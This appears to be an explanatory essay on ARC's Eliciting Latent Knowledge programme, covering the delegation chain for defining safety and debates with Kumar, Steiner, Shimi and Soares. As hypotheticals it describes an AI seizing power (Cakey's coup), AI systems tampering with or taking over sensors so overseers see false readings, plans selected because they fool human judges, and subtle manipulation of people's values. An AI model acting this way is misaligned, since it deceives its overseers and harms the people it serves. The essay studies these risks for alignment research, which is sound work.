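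The approach fails when people have no explanation to begin with, as with Bob's 7. In these cases, an honest answer can't contradict what they believe, so it won't reveal an influence that works only where explanations are missing. ARC has a separate plan for manipulation that nobody can recognise.

### The delegation chain

An AI that answers honestly still needs a goal. Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary AI called Cakey to illustrate what could happen if that goal is bad. Cakey is trained on a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious its cakes are. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. ARC wants to keep the knowledge Cakey would have gained but replace the score. A human with AI assistance would instead score predicted futures, roughly by checking that people are safe and still have plenty of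 options, and that people in the future will get to decide what to do with the world.

The delegation chain replaces the obvious question to ask an AI, how good the consequences of an action would be, with a long series of smaller questions. Asking about the consequences directly goes far beyond narrow elicitation, and people today might not understand the concepts in an honest answer.

A person first looks at what might happen to them over the next 24 hours and decides how much they like it, using narrow questions to check the facts. This local judgement gives a utility function that covers a single day. The person also decides whom to trust with the next judgement. They will usually pick themselves tomorrow, because people tend to trust similar versions of themselves. They might pick someone else if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely, although even then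 they might prefer to think for longer before handing over.

Call today's person *H*₀. The AI is considering many possible worlds, each of which would follow from a different action, and most of them contain people whom *H*₀ could pick. In the simplest version, where every action has a certain result, the procedure runs like this:

1. *H*₀ picks a favourite from all the people in all these worlds. Call this person *H*₁.
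2. *H*₁ picks a favourite, *H*₂, from the same worlds. Nobody can consult *H*₁, who exists only in a possible future, so the AI predicts what *H*₁ would say.
3. *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time, up to a final delegate, *H*ₙ.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts *H*ₙ would like best.

If *U*ₜ(*h*) stands for how much *H*ₜ would like to delegate to a person *h*, and *V*ₙ(*a*) for how much *H*ₙ would like an action *a*, then:

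*H*ₜ₊₁ = the person *h* with the highest *U*ₜ(*h*)

chosen action = the action *a* with the highest *V*ₙ(*a*)

The chain defines a score that the AI estimates when it chooses an action, much as the SmartVault's AI estimated people's verdicts on footage, so none of these people has to live through the chain before the AI acts. The AI would mostly use shortcuts rather than imagine every world in detail. The hope is that each delegate will be a little wiser than the last, so that later ones have sensible opinions about matters that *H*₀ can't judge, such as the moral status of an alien form of life.

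Christiano and colleagues illustrate one round with an AI that could lock a door or leave it unlocked. *H*₁ is the person as they would be tomorrow if the AI locked it, and *H*′₁ is the same person tomorrow if it didn't. Today's person asks the AI whether each is really them or just somebody who looks like them, whether anyone has hurt them, and whether they have eaten. *H*′₁ missed a meal and *H*₁ did not, so today's person is inclined to pick *H*₁, without trying to work out how locking the door would affect the next century.

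In this simple version, the meal affects only who judges next, and the AI locks the door only if *H*ₙ would favour that. Christiano and colleagues say that in a realistic version, each delegate would help choose between worlds as well as between people. The missed meal would then also count directly against leaving the door unlocked.

Over a single day, liking what happened to someone usually goes with trusting their judgement, as it does in the example. But *H*′₁ might have missed dinner because a friend was talking her out of a foolish decision, leaving her hungrier than *H*₁ but better fit to judge. Trust seems to matter more for the chain, and facts about meals and injuries are weaker evidence of it. To help people choose between candidates, Christiano and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could debate the choice, with each having to support its predictions with answers obtained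 through ELK.

Uncertainty complicates the procedure. An action can turn out in several ways, so a delegate picks a probability distribution over successors, and the next step needs a rule for combining the preferences of everyone in that distribution. Christiano and colleagues think this problem is difficult but solvable. A delegate may also find that none of the available options for tomorrow is good. If the AI can't get them food tonight, they would rather it had acted differently earlier, and using that preference to guide what the AI does now is complicated. The AI also has to answer conditional questions, such as what a person would say next week if it took one action today and another later. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this is a reasonable thing to ask of an AI, but they think it might be possible because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such questions anyway,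 at least implicitly.

The scheme assumes a solution to ELK. Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. The agent may instead learn to say whatever humans would judge to be true, as the human simulator does. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that work without a guarantee, or, apparently, strategies that also look at how a model computes its answers. Some of ARC's proposed remedies are of that second type, such as penalising a reporter for computation time. The theorem makes honest answers harder to guarantee, but it doesn't address whether people could define safety if they had them.

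### What the chain takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that they call critical:

1. It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
2. People are content with a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Until then, the AI does "the basics" as present moral views define them, and doing so is compatible with gathering resources and keeping people safe.
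3. The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as ARC's report does.
4. The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation equally well.

The standard for the AI's reasoning is low, since any system powerful enough to need this plan could presumably follow the argument for it. The standard for people is harder to assess, because every delegate has to meet it and small errors could build up along the chain.

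The case depends most on the assumption that safety is fairly easy to provide. When the AI can feed one person only by letting another go hungry, comparing two tomorrows means ranking losses, as in the rescue from the burning building. If such choices are rare, applying the plan's terms takes little information about values. That information includes the ordinary meanings of "fed" and "unhurt" and the fact that people prefer to be both, which language models learned years ago. If such choices are common, the terms have to include many trade-offs, and restricting comparisons to short spans excludes fewer hard cases than it seemed to. How common they are depends on what the world is like when powerful AI arrives, so analysing the word "safe" can't settle the question.

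Christiano has called the assumptions about safety and waiting "strategy stealing". The idea is that if an unaligned AI can gain influence over the long-term future, an AI working for people can do much the same on their behalf. One reason for doubt is that some goals are easier to pursue. An AI that is waiting for people to reach conclusions has to keep them alive until they do, while an AI whose only goal is making paperclips doesn't have to feed anyone or leave them air to breathe. Providing food and shelter would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources in a peaceful economy, but having to protect living humans would be a serious handicap in a war involving engineered diseases.

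Waiting may also be less neutral than it sounds. People disagree about what counts as a basic moral duty. Some would include closing factory farms, and others would call that an imposition. If delegates a century from now conclude that the farms were an atrocity, an AI that did only "the basics" will have let it continue while they decided. This doesn't undermine the claim that people can put off most moral questions, but it does mean that doing so can allow serious harm to continue.

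### Acting for people whose wishes nobody can predict

Although the chain ends with a distant delegate, Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI doesn't have to predict in detail what people will think in the far future, which they don't expect any AI to do. Whatever people conclude, they will be better placed to act on it if they are alive and control plenty of resources. The AI can therefore keep them safe, acquire what Christiano and colleagues call flexible influence, and use it once people know what they want. Similarly, a trustee can invest an orphan's inheritance sensibly without knowing what career the child will choose.

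Acquiring influence over the distant future is hard, but an AI working for people only has to be about as good at it as its rivals. If no AI can do it, one working for people loses nothing by concentrating on the near term. If an unaligned AI can do it, it must have some way of reasoning about how today's actions lead to power later, and an equally capable AI can reason in the same way for people's benefit. The AI working for people also has to make the fairly obvious prediction that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless.

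Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the chain of delegates. An unaligned AI has to do much the same reasoning about a long series of delegates, exotic as that sounds, because it gathers resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for the copies after them. ARC's AI has to do extra work only to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

The chain improves on Christiano's 2012 definition, which could leave an AI with nothing to guide it. If every delegate helps choose between worlds, the AI has some guidance from the first day, because it can see that *H*₁ has had dinner.

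Even so, an AI can't always tell what keeps options open without knowing something about values. It could cover a rainforest with solar panels and leave future people with more energy and no rainforest. Whether they have more options or fewer depends on what they turn out to care about. Present moral views would rule out the worst of these trades, and an AI that was unsure could leave irreplaceable things alone. To do that, it would need to know roughly what people might miss, which is much less than a complete ranking of outcomes. This caution could still slow it down in competition with an AI that doesn't try to preserve such things.

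### Which kinds of safety a local judgement covers

The argument from ambiguity works best for dangers that people understand and that show up within a day, such as injury, hunger, imprisonment or kidnapping. It also covers deceptive camera footage, however advanced the method, because such footage isn't produced in the normal way.

Judging safety locally works less well for slow harm. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change to the atmosphere that has no obvious effect at first but gradually drives people mad. Each day looks fine to someone comparing it with the day before. By the time something has gone badly wrong, the consequences may be too subtle and too far from present experience for an outside observer to notice. It is always clear whether people are alive and have eaten, so ambiguity gives no warning. They suggest keeping people, where possible, in the sort of conditions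 to which humans are adapted, and making changes slowly. An AI could follow this advice without knowing why the new air is harmful, but it would have to look further ahead than 24 hours. They regard the problem as a general hazard of rapid technological change rather than part of alignment. That may be fair, but the plan still depends on solving it, because people have to stay sane while they reflect.

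A daily check is also weak against bad influences. It can establish that nobody shot you, but not that nobody misled you.

Safety for a whole population raises a different difficulty. Christiano and colleagues describe the chain for one person and think the description applies almost word for word to a group of friends, a firm or a neighbourhood. One person judging the next 24 hours may consider their family but not a stranger on another continent. If the judge is a group, the facts are no harder to establish, but somebody has to decide how much each member's bad day counts. This difficulty doesn't come from the word "safe", since people who agree about who is hungry may still disagree about who should eat first.

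### Implants and uploading

An AI that avoided every unclear case might also prevent changes that people want. Suppose a deaf woman gets a cochlear implant, which converts sound into electrical signals and passes them to her auditory nerve. When the doorbell rings, she answers the door because the implant made her nerve fire. People don't normally hear a doorbell this way, so a crude rule against abnormal histories would forbid it.

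ARC's method doesn't have to be that crude, because honest answers reveal the history and a person then decides whether they like it. The woman asked for her implant and it does what she expected, whereas Bob knew nothing about the machine in his head. Suppose instead that Bob had lost part of his memory in an accident and had chosen the same hardware to supply the facts he used to know. It would still be false that he says "Paris" because he remembers it from school, but he could hear the true explanation and be happy with it.

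Uploading, which means transferring the workings of a person's brain to a computer, is a harder case. A woman could learn from honest answers that a program behaves like her because someone scanned her brain and copied its structure, or because machines replaced her neurons one at a time over a month. She could not learn from them whether the program would be her, or whether it would be conscious. Philosophers disagree about this, and some think a person could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. ARC could set aside the question of identity for the chair and ask only about its history, but the woman can't, because she most wants to know whether she would survive.

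The cautious choice is for her to delegate to her ordinary self tomorrow rather than to an upload. Each later delegate does the same until one understands uploading well enough to decide. Treating the unclear case as bad would then postpone uploading without banning it. The delegates don't have to remain biological, and Christiano and colleagues explicitly allow a person to delegate to a machine.

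What counts as familiar conditions can also change along the way. For a delegate who has spent thirty years among people with memory implants, another such implant is a clear case. As with the strawberry, somebody could trace a much-altered person's history back, through changes that each earlier self understood and chose, to a human who was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope to use this sort of reasoning to show that human reflection is working correctly.

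Waiting is a good answer only if people don't fall too far behind while they wait. If uploads think a thousand times faster than everyone else and soon own most of the economy, people who put off uploading will have lost most of their say in the future. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the main priority, and want people who take the conservative path to stay competitive. An AI could help by gathering resources for them as fast as their rivals do, but that again assumes it can pursue influence without endangering the people it works for.

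Some people can't wait. Suppose a man with weeks to live can either upload now or die. No available plan leads to a future in which he is obviously safe. He can name someone else to continue the chain, so the larger plan can go on without him. But for himself, he must choose between an outcome that nobody can classify and one that is clearly bad, and an AI that treated every unclear outcome as a failure might make that choice for him. It would probably be better for the AI to leave the decision to him. Its designers then wouldn't have to settle whether an upload is the same person, but he would, within weeks and using the concepts he has now.

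## Late 2021 and 2022: whether familiar concepts stay clear, and whether the difficulty lies elsewhere

ARC designed its plan to keep most people out of the dying man's position, where a familiar concept gives no answer and the decision can't wait. Some of the first readers of ARC's report doubted that the plan would do this. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC's call for contest entries, describes the organisation's goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, meaning questions that have an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. Ramana Kumar and Charlie Steiner wondered whether the answers would stay unambiguous. Adam Shimi wondered whether the model would know them, and Nate Soares thought the hardest part of alignment lay elsewhere.

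### Misleading evidence and unsettled questions

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, Kumar distinguished two reasons a person might misjudge a situation. In what he called problem 1, the evidence misleads them, as when a photograph covers the lens. Anyone who could look inside the vault would know the answer.

In problem 2, the world has become so strange that people need to think further to decide what the answer should be, and seeing more would not help. Someone could know the position of every atom in a frozen brain and still not know whether to call it a person. This matters for value specification because deciding how to extend a concept often involves people's values in a way that finding out a fact need not. If ARC's plan only has to solve problem 1, it may well avoid most of the difficulty of specifying values.

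Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave slightly different replies. Cotra thought ARC was setting problem 2 aside, but added that the method of a theft could be beyond human comprehension as long as people could understand the outcome.

Christiano agreed that the distinction was real and that ARC was working on problem 1, but he didn't want to sort whole states of the world into those people understand and those they don't. A single state could contain a normal room and a crazy one, and questions about the normal room would be easy while questions about the crazy one would be hard. In reality, the normal and crazy parts would be much more mixed up. He expected most strange states to translate into human terms well enough. The translation would lose details that matter for predicting what happens next, so people would experience those details as noise, perhaps very surprising noise.

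Xu suspected that Kumar's two problems might be the same phenomenon, and said ARC did want to solve part of problem 2. He wanted an AI to answer questions about diamonds however alien the world became. He said this would take no further deliberation, because the right answer is roughly what a person would say if the sensors were working as intended. This mattered in practice because the world might become strange much faster than people could understand it. People could still use unambiguous questions to get AI systems to give them surroundings they understand, where they can deliberate.

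Xu also suggested treating the clarity of the question as "an empirical claim about diamonds". This seems right. The word "diamond" is clear in practice because carbon atoms form a few very different structures, and we rarely come across anything in between. If somebody learned to make stones in which every tenth carbon atom was silicon, "Is there a diamond in the vault?" might no longer have a clear answer, even though nobody had changed what the word meant. The claim could therefore stop being true, particularly if a powerful AI is making new things.

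### Facts that nobody could check

Kumar didn't accept that a question could have an unambiguous answer if no set of observations would reveal it to a person. He thought the two kinds of ambiguity were the same, though he allowed that this depended on what counts as an observation. Observing the world always involves acting on it. If tiny machines are filtering what you see, you could observe the diamond by disabling them and then looking. Some observations may also be impossible because nobody can carry out the steps they require.

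Christiano answered that it was easy to construct cases where the diamond had plainly stayed or gone, but no sequence of human actions would reveal which. He suggested imagining a toy universe simple enough for us to see exactly which features lead its inhabitants to believe in diamonds. We could then check whether those features were present in a given situation, whatever the inhabitants were able to find out. So a case has a clear answer if the answer is clear to the person describing it, who can see all of it.

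The disagreement came up again over Kumar's proposed remedy, an added SmartVault component that would suggest experiments whose results people would confidently predict wrongly. If the AI had tampered with something, a good experiment would expose it. He proposed this because of his intuition that beliefs about the world have to make some difference to what we expect to experience.

Xu saw a dilemma. If the component may suggest any experiment, it can always surprise people, even when the AI has guarded the diamond perfectly. For example, it could suggest mixing a thousand chemicals that people expect to do nothing, and the mixture could produce self-replicating protein assemblies. If it may suggest only experiments that people understand, some tampering will go undetected. Xu's example was a person replaced with a copy that makes subtly different moral judgements, for reasons people don't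 understand, but passes every test they know how to run.

Kumar said he didn't yet believe that such undetectable tampering existed. After further objections from others, he agreed that his proposal had real problems. I think Christiano and Xu had the stronger argument, since a thief who reliably forges the result of every test has still taken the diamond. But Xu's copy is a much harder case than the missing diamond, because the original person has clearly gone, but it is much less clear how different someone's moral judgements would have to be before the difference mattered.

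### What a search does to a familiar concept

Steiner objected that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world and isn't simply "out there in the diamond". Someone who keeps a diamond as an investment may not mind if a jeweller swaps it for an equally good one, while someone who inherited it from a grandmother may mind a great deal. We can usually ignore such details, but Steiner expected trouble when there was pressure to find the cases where they matter. An AI exerts that pressure when it compares a huge number of plans.

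He did not object to identifying some judgements that people make competently and eliciting the knowledge relevant to them. But he worried about a version of the narrow approach that assumes people are competent at every judgement of interest until something goes wrong.

A made-up example shows why competence in ordinary cases is not enough. Suppose people judge all but one plan in a million correctly, and an AI searches through a billion plans. About a thousand of those plans will fool people. If being misjudged is unrelated to a plan's score, the winning plan has only a one-in-a-million chance of being one that fools people. If the misjudged plans tend to get the best scores, the winner will almost certainly be one of them. For the same level of accuracy, the risk therefore depends on whether the features that fool people also help a plan win.

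There is some reason to expect that they would. Elsewhere in the same thread, a participant defending ARC's counterexamples argued that tampering with the sensors is about equally difficult whatever the task, while achieving the real goal gets harder as the task does. For example, guarding a diamond may be easier than forging the footage if the thief is an amateur, but perhaps not if the thief is brilliant. The same could be true of concepts, if producing something that barely counts as a safe person is easier than keeping a person safe.

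ARC's plan is itself a source of this pressure. Its AI has to keep people safe while gathering resources as quickly as its rivals do, so any resources it doesn't use for safety can go toward gaining influence. ARC's answer to ambiguity helps, because if people reject plans with unclear outcomes, there is no advantage in finding an outcome they recognise as unclear. But the search may then favour outcomes that fall outside the concept without looking unclear, and the rule doesn't protect against those.

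Steiner also doubted that there is such a thing as the judgement a person would make if they knew all the facts. People can learn the same facts in different ways and reach different conclusions, even in only mildly interesting cases.

Christiano replied that ARC only asks an AI to avoid answers that are unambiguously bad. He considered an answer probably acceptable if some way of revealing the facts would lead a person to agree with the AI, and that agreement is defensible. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently but the AI's failure to give the "correct" answer would be catastrophic. He also pointed out that ELK never involves asking how good an outcome is, and that ambiguity about that is fairly different from ambiguity about whether a diamond stayed in a room.

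Steiner responded that people sometimes make catastrophic judgements, so an idea isn't shown to be good just because some human agrees with it. Running into such cases by accident might be tolerable, but an AI's optimization could push its plans towards the limits of human judgement.

Christiano's test seems reasonable as a standard of honesty, since we can hardly accuse an AI of lying when it gives an answer that a sensible, informed person would give. But the test would be too lenient for choosing plans, because a search could select plans that have one flattering description. People could use a stricter test for plans and reject any plan if their view of it changed when somebody described the facts differently. This would fit ARC's advice to avoid unclear futures, although people would have to hear several descriptions of each plan and would lose some good plans.

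Kumar then partly sided with ARC. He agreed that what people believe can depend on how they came to believe it. But he read ARC as postponing that problem for as long as possible, since many failures of ELK don't depend on it and researchers could work on those until only the path-dependent cases remained.

### From diamonds to people

"Human" wasn't hard to apply in 2021, and Xu's idea of an empirical claim helps explain why. Our closest living relatives are chimpanzees, which nobody mistakes for people, and the species in between are extinct. If Neanderthals had survived, people might have argued constantly about the boundary. Even now the boundary is unclear at the beginning of life and sometimes at the end. Powerful AI could fill the gap with uploads, edited copies and partial brains, making the concept unclear at about the time people were relying on it.

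Asking about causal history, as ARC recommends, deals with many of these cases, since people can object to the swap without knowing whether a copy is human.

"Safe" is harder, because even in ordinary life safe situations shade gradually into unsafe ones. Suppose an AI adds a mild sedative to the water supply. People stay alive and fed and have fewer accidents, but their calm has a plainly abnormal cause, so people who asked about it would probably reject the plan. Suppose instead that the AI makes sedatives slightly cheaper each year and doctors gradually prescribe more of them. Every prescription has a familiar explanation, and many patients benefit. After twenty years, half the population may be too drowsy to object to anything. As with ARC's slow change to the atmosphere, each day would look fine, and there may never be a date on which people clearly stopped being safe.

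An AI could avoid this example by tracking how many people take sedatives and keeping the number near its present level. But similar changes could happen in entertainment, working hours or family size, and people would welcome some of them. Deciding which trends to stop requires information about what people value. It might still require far less than a complete ranking of outcomes, particularly if the AI slowed every large trend and let people decide. Even so, the examples show that we can't infer the clarity of "safe" from the clarity of "diamond". By the working test introduced earlier, the information needed to apply "safe" grows with the number of borderline trends the plan would cause, and Steiner's argument gives a reason to expect more of them than chance would produce.

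### Studying clear failures without exact definitions

Christiano told Kumar that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". He was much more comfortable using the idea to judge a particular counterexample than trying to define it formally. It was easy to find cases in which an algorithm failed unambiguously. Making the concepts more precise would have been important if every counterexample to ARC's proposals had involved a borderline case, where people could argue about whether the diamond had really stayed in the room.

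As a research policy, this makes sense. You can call a lock that opens without a key a bad lock without defining security. When ARC announced the prize, it could describe a case for every training strategy its researchers had thought of in which the model would give a plainly bad answer even though it had the information to give a better one. Because every strategy failed in a clear case, the borderline cases did not yet matter.

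Christiano admitted that his methodological point wasn't obvious. He said that precise definitions might help researchers find a solution even if they weren't needed to reject the current proposals, and that the existing counterexamples might have flaws ARC hadn't noticed. He invited people to push back on both points and said he felt "pretty comfortable" for the moment.

His defence is weaker once a strategy has passed every clear test. Researchers choose counterexamples that are easy to judge, but a powerful search would not be limited to such cases and might settle on exactly the ones they had left for later. Several researchers have since tried to define the relevant notions exactly.

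### A predictor that loses track of the diamond

Up to this point, everyone had assumed that the AI knows where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?* (2022), Shimi's write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a predictor that doesn't know, even though it has enough information to work it out.

The AI considers a plan to take over every sensor without leaving any trace in the readings. The sensors then report what they would have reported if the AI had done nothing. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix". Anything may happen to the diamond afterwards, as long as the false readings continue. If somebody steals the diamond, we would expect a direct translator to answer "no" when asked whether it is in the vault.

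But the predictor's job is only to predict readings. Write *d*ₜ for the real diamond's position at time *t* and *m*ₜ for the position of the imaginary diamond in the false readings. Before the takeover, the readings depend on *d*ₜ, and afterwards they depend only on *m*ₜ. A predictor that saves effort can therefore manage with a single variable:

*x*ₜ = *d*ₜ before the takeover, and *m*ₜ after it

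Nothing it has to predict depends on the real diamond any more, so it stops tracking that diamond and reuses the variable for the imaginary one. A direct translator that faithfully reports *x*ₜ will then answer "yes" whether or not anyone has stolen the real diamond.

Shimi thinks this design is possible and somewhat more efficient than tracking both diamonds, though he doesn't claim it is likely. It still matters to Christiano and colleagues because they want training strategies that work even in the worst case.

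People could deal with this case by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to track tampering, because otherwise it couldn't safely stop tracking the real diamond. Shimi then changes the plan so that the AI builds a second AI, a "child" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the readings will look normal whatever happens, much as you could predict losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen without predicting the moves. It may therefore stop tracking anything after the child is built, including whether the child tampers with the sensors. People would then have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

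Each time, there seems to be some question that would reveal the problem. Shimi worries that the questions keep getting more general, and that people might need to know all of them before they could trust the answer to a simple question about a diamond.

One commenter asked how this would lead to disaster, since an AI can't carry out a betrayal using information it doesn't have. Shimi answered that one component might predict while another planned, so the planner could prepare a betrayal that the predictor had no information about. The commenter had imagined a different design, in which a large shared network does most of the computation and small output components attached to it predict, plan and report. The reporter could then use any information the planner had. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply to such a system. He now saw the post as basically a hardness result for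 ELK without access to the planner, and he noted that ARC's report doesn't state that such access is needed.

That concession doesn't cover every design. Another commenter pointed out that the simplest planner for ARC's setup would be a brute-force search over sequences of actions. Such a search can find a plan that works without representing why it works, so access to the planner may reveal very little. The first commenter thought separating the planner from the rest was a bad idea anyway, because whoever makes a plan knows things about it that an inspector can't easily recover. Plagiarism, for example, is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone.

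ARC's question about causal history may work better here than Shimi's growing list. If people ask why the footage will look normal, the predictor can't honestly answer that a camera will be pointing at a diamond, because its own prediction depends on the takeover. With the child AI, the honest answer would be that the child will make sure the footage looks normal. But the answer would be the same for a trustworthy child that simply guarded the diamond. People could refuse to let the AI build anything it can't predict, but they would then fall behind rivals who allow it.

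None of this requires a theory of human values, since "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" is a factual question. Shimi's predictor makes the first half of ARC's plan harder to carry out, but does not support the charge that the plan's concepts are value-laden.

### Soares on where the hard part lies

Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that ELK and many other proposals addressed the wrong problem. He had described the problem he thought they should address in his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects a capable system at some point to become competent in a wide range of new areas quite suddenly, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He also expects the properties that had kept the system aligned to generalize much less well than its abilities.

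Soares gave two reasons why ELK would not help with this. First, the new abilities might not come from the training process that people were using to correct the system, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Second, the system's concepts might change faster than the reporter could follow. Soares compared this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. A researcher might decode the visual cortex and feel confident, until the animals invented language and began to think about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and somebody would have to keep it honest through the same changes.

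Soares thinks the difficulty would remain even for a goal with no human values in it. His example is an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is fairly easy to define, but he believes we have basically no idea how to build a system that would keep pursuing that goal after a sharp left turn. If he is right, the hardest part of the problem would remain unsolved even with a perfectly clear definition of "safe".

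In a passage about truthful AI, Soares came closer to the dispute over value-laden concepts. He considers truth a much harder target than diamond, because telling someone the truth involves their state of mind. Somebody has to decide what an AI can leave out and still be honest, and which translations of its alien concepts into human ones would be manipulative. Narrow elicitation reduces this problem, since a plain "no" leaves little room for selective emphasis. But the problem returns when the answer is a causal history, because any such history leaves out nearly everything.

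Christiano replied beneath the post. He listed several ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training: it might search for good policies internally, contain patterns of thought that spread because they acquire influence, deliberately improve its own thinking, or deploy new algorithms. He agreed that some of these were real problems but didn't think any was fatal to ARC's approach. He explained that ARC usually considers one small training step at a time, assumes the reporter is good before the step, and tries to find a good one after it. He thought Soares's point about unfamiliar concepts either restated the worry that ELK might be unsolvable or repeated the point about abilities gained outside ordinary training. He wanted Soares to describe a particular computation an AI might perform and explain why a reporter would fail on it.

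Wentworth objected that this way of working assumes that stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to discuss examples of a difficulty and say why they defeat particular approaches, not stating it formally. He compared ARC to a cryptographer who is fixing a known kind of attack while a sceptic complains that the real trouble is that security is hard. He argued that if there is a deeper pattern, it should be possible to show it in particular cases.

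Christiano's demand is fair, and Soares's comparisons with evolution are not strong evidence about how a trained network will change. But people had little experience of systems as capable as the ones in dispute, so the lack of a detailed failure story was only modestly reassuring. Soares has the same complaint about diamonds, so his argument doesn't directly address whether "safe" is value-laden, but it does matter for ARC's restriction to familiar conditions. A sudden jump in ability would probably make the world strange very quickly, and Xu had given that possibility as a reason to rely on narrow questions. If Soares is right, the reporter would be most likely to fail during the same period.

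## ARC's plan for manipulation that nobody can recognise

Even if ARC had a reporter that kept working through a sudden jump in ability, it would miss one kind of harm, subtle manipulation that changes a person's later conclusions without anything happening that they would recognise as wrong. A clever conversation might do this, and a daily check can't rule that out. Christiano and colleagues also give the more exotic example of a virus that has few visible short-term effects but eventually transforms what people value.

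ARC's plan is especially vulnerable to this kind of harm because it uses people's later conclusions to define what is good. If somebody has corrupted those conclusions, an AI that honestly follows them will pursue the wrong thing, and nobody will object.

### What honest answers leave out

As with Bob's choice of 7, people attribute much of what shapes them to chance, such as which remarks stay with them for years. Christiano and colleagues concede that in such cases ELK can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

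The concession has limits. Suppose people see footage of a happy town and can't follow how the AI brought it about. They can still use narrow answers to find out whether the townspeople are safe or all dead, with something else producing the footage, but not whether something is steering what the townspeople will believe in ten years.

Insisting that people hear only the truth doesn't help much either. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on whether anyone can define manipulation without drawing on human values, points out that a speaker can manipulate people with only true statements by choosing their order and emphasis. A commenter on the post gives a numerical example, restated here with two slot machines. You think machine A pays £1 a go on average and machine B pays £2. In fact they pay about 50p and 67p, so you overrate both but would correctly choose B. Somebody then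 shows you hundreds of genuine results from B and none from A. You learn that B pays about 67p, still believe that A pays £1, and switch to A. Your choice is now worse even though your beliefs are more accurate, and an honest answer about whether the results are genuine wouldn't alert you to the problem.

The straightforward remedy would be ambitious elicitation, which ARC's methods probably can't achieve. Christiano and colleagues accept that researchers may need to focus on approaches that could scale to ambitious elicitation if nothing else can deal with subtle manipulation. So the case for narrow elicitation depends partly on finding another way to deal with it.

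### Averaging over advertisements

Under ARC's proposal, people wouldn't ask the AI about subtle manipulation, or even whether their neurons were full of tiny machines that could make the neurons fire but were currently doing little. The proposal relies on this kind of harmful influence being rare unless someone selects for it. Very few things that could happen to you today would make you devote your life to paperclips, so if you end up doing so, somebody probably searched through many possible influences to find one that worked.

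Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. A woman watches the marketer's ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. She can look back over her thinking and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that judged outcomes by her considered conclusions would count this as a great success and have no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

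Before she watched it, though, she had no strong preference about which advertisement she saw. ARC's idea is to consult all the versions of her who might have resulted. Let *W* be the set of possible worlds that look equally good to her beforehand, and let *v*(*o*, *w*) be the score she would give outcome *o* after thinking things over in world *w*. The rule is then:

score(*o*) = the average of *v*(*o*, *w*) over all the worlds *w* in *W*

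As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 advertisements she would be equally happy to see, and only one would convert her. After seeing any of the other 999, she would rate a world full of paperclips 0 out of 100 and an ordinary good future 90. After seeing the one that works, she would rate the paperclips 100 and the ordinary future 0.

| | Paperclip future | Ordinary good future |
|---|---|---|
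| Her verdict after the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 0 |
| Average over all 1,000 advertisements | 0.1 | 89.91 |

The paperclips lose by a huge margin under the average. The average also gives the AI a reason to act early, because the marketer's advertisement now leads towards a future that scores 0.1. The AI does better if it keeps her from seeing the advertisement, or doesn't help with the paperclips afterwards. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it was manipulative.

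The rule is attractive by this reference's working test because it contains no list of psychological tricks and no theory of fair persuasion. The only information it needs about the woman's values is which worlds look equally good to her beforehand and what she would conclude in each, and the AI can predict both. If the rule worked as stated, people could protect their deliberation from corruption without first defining "uncorrupted".

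But this result depends on counting the advertisements equally. If the AI weighted each one by how likely she was to see it, the marketer's choice would get nearly all the weight, and the average would go back to almost 100 for paperclips. The weights have to reflect what would happen if nobody were choosing advertisements with her conclusions in mind. It is also unclear how to count near-duplicates. If the marketer made 2,000 copies of the successful advertisement, each with a slightly different blue background, and each copy counted separately, the converts would outnumber everyone else. Christiano and colleagues say that making the idea formal involves "a ton of complications" and offer it only as their best guess. They think it is plausible enough that researchers shouldn't reject an ELK method merely because it can't recognise subtle manipulation.

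### More than one manipulator

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a difficulty in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report. If AI systems with different goals agree to adopt a single merged goal in most possible worlds, most of the advertisements a person sees would promote that goal. Most versions of the person would then come to share it, and averaging across those versions would favour it. Dai added that averaging would give such systems an extra incentive to merge.

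Christiano replied that two AIs are enough to cause this sort of trouble. If both try to manipulate the same person, one will succeed whenever the other fails, so varying only one AI's decision doesn't change what the person concludes. He hoped to vary all the decisions at once.

An example with invented numbers shows why that would help. Each of two AIs can choose from 1,000 advertisements, one of which would persuade the viewer to favour paperclips. If we vary the first AI's choice while the second keeps using its successful advertisement, the viewer is persuaded in all 1,000 cases. If we vary both choices, there are a million pairs, and only 1,999 of them, about 0.2%, include a successful advertisement.

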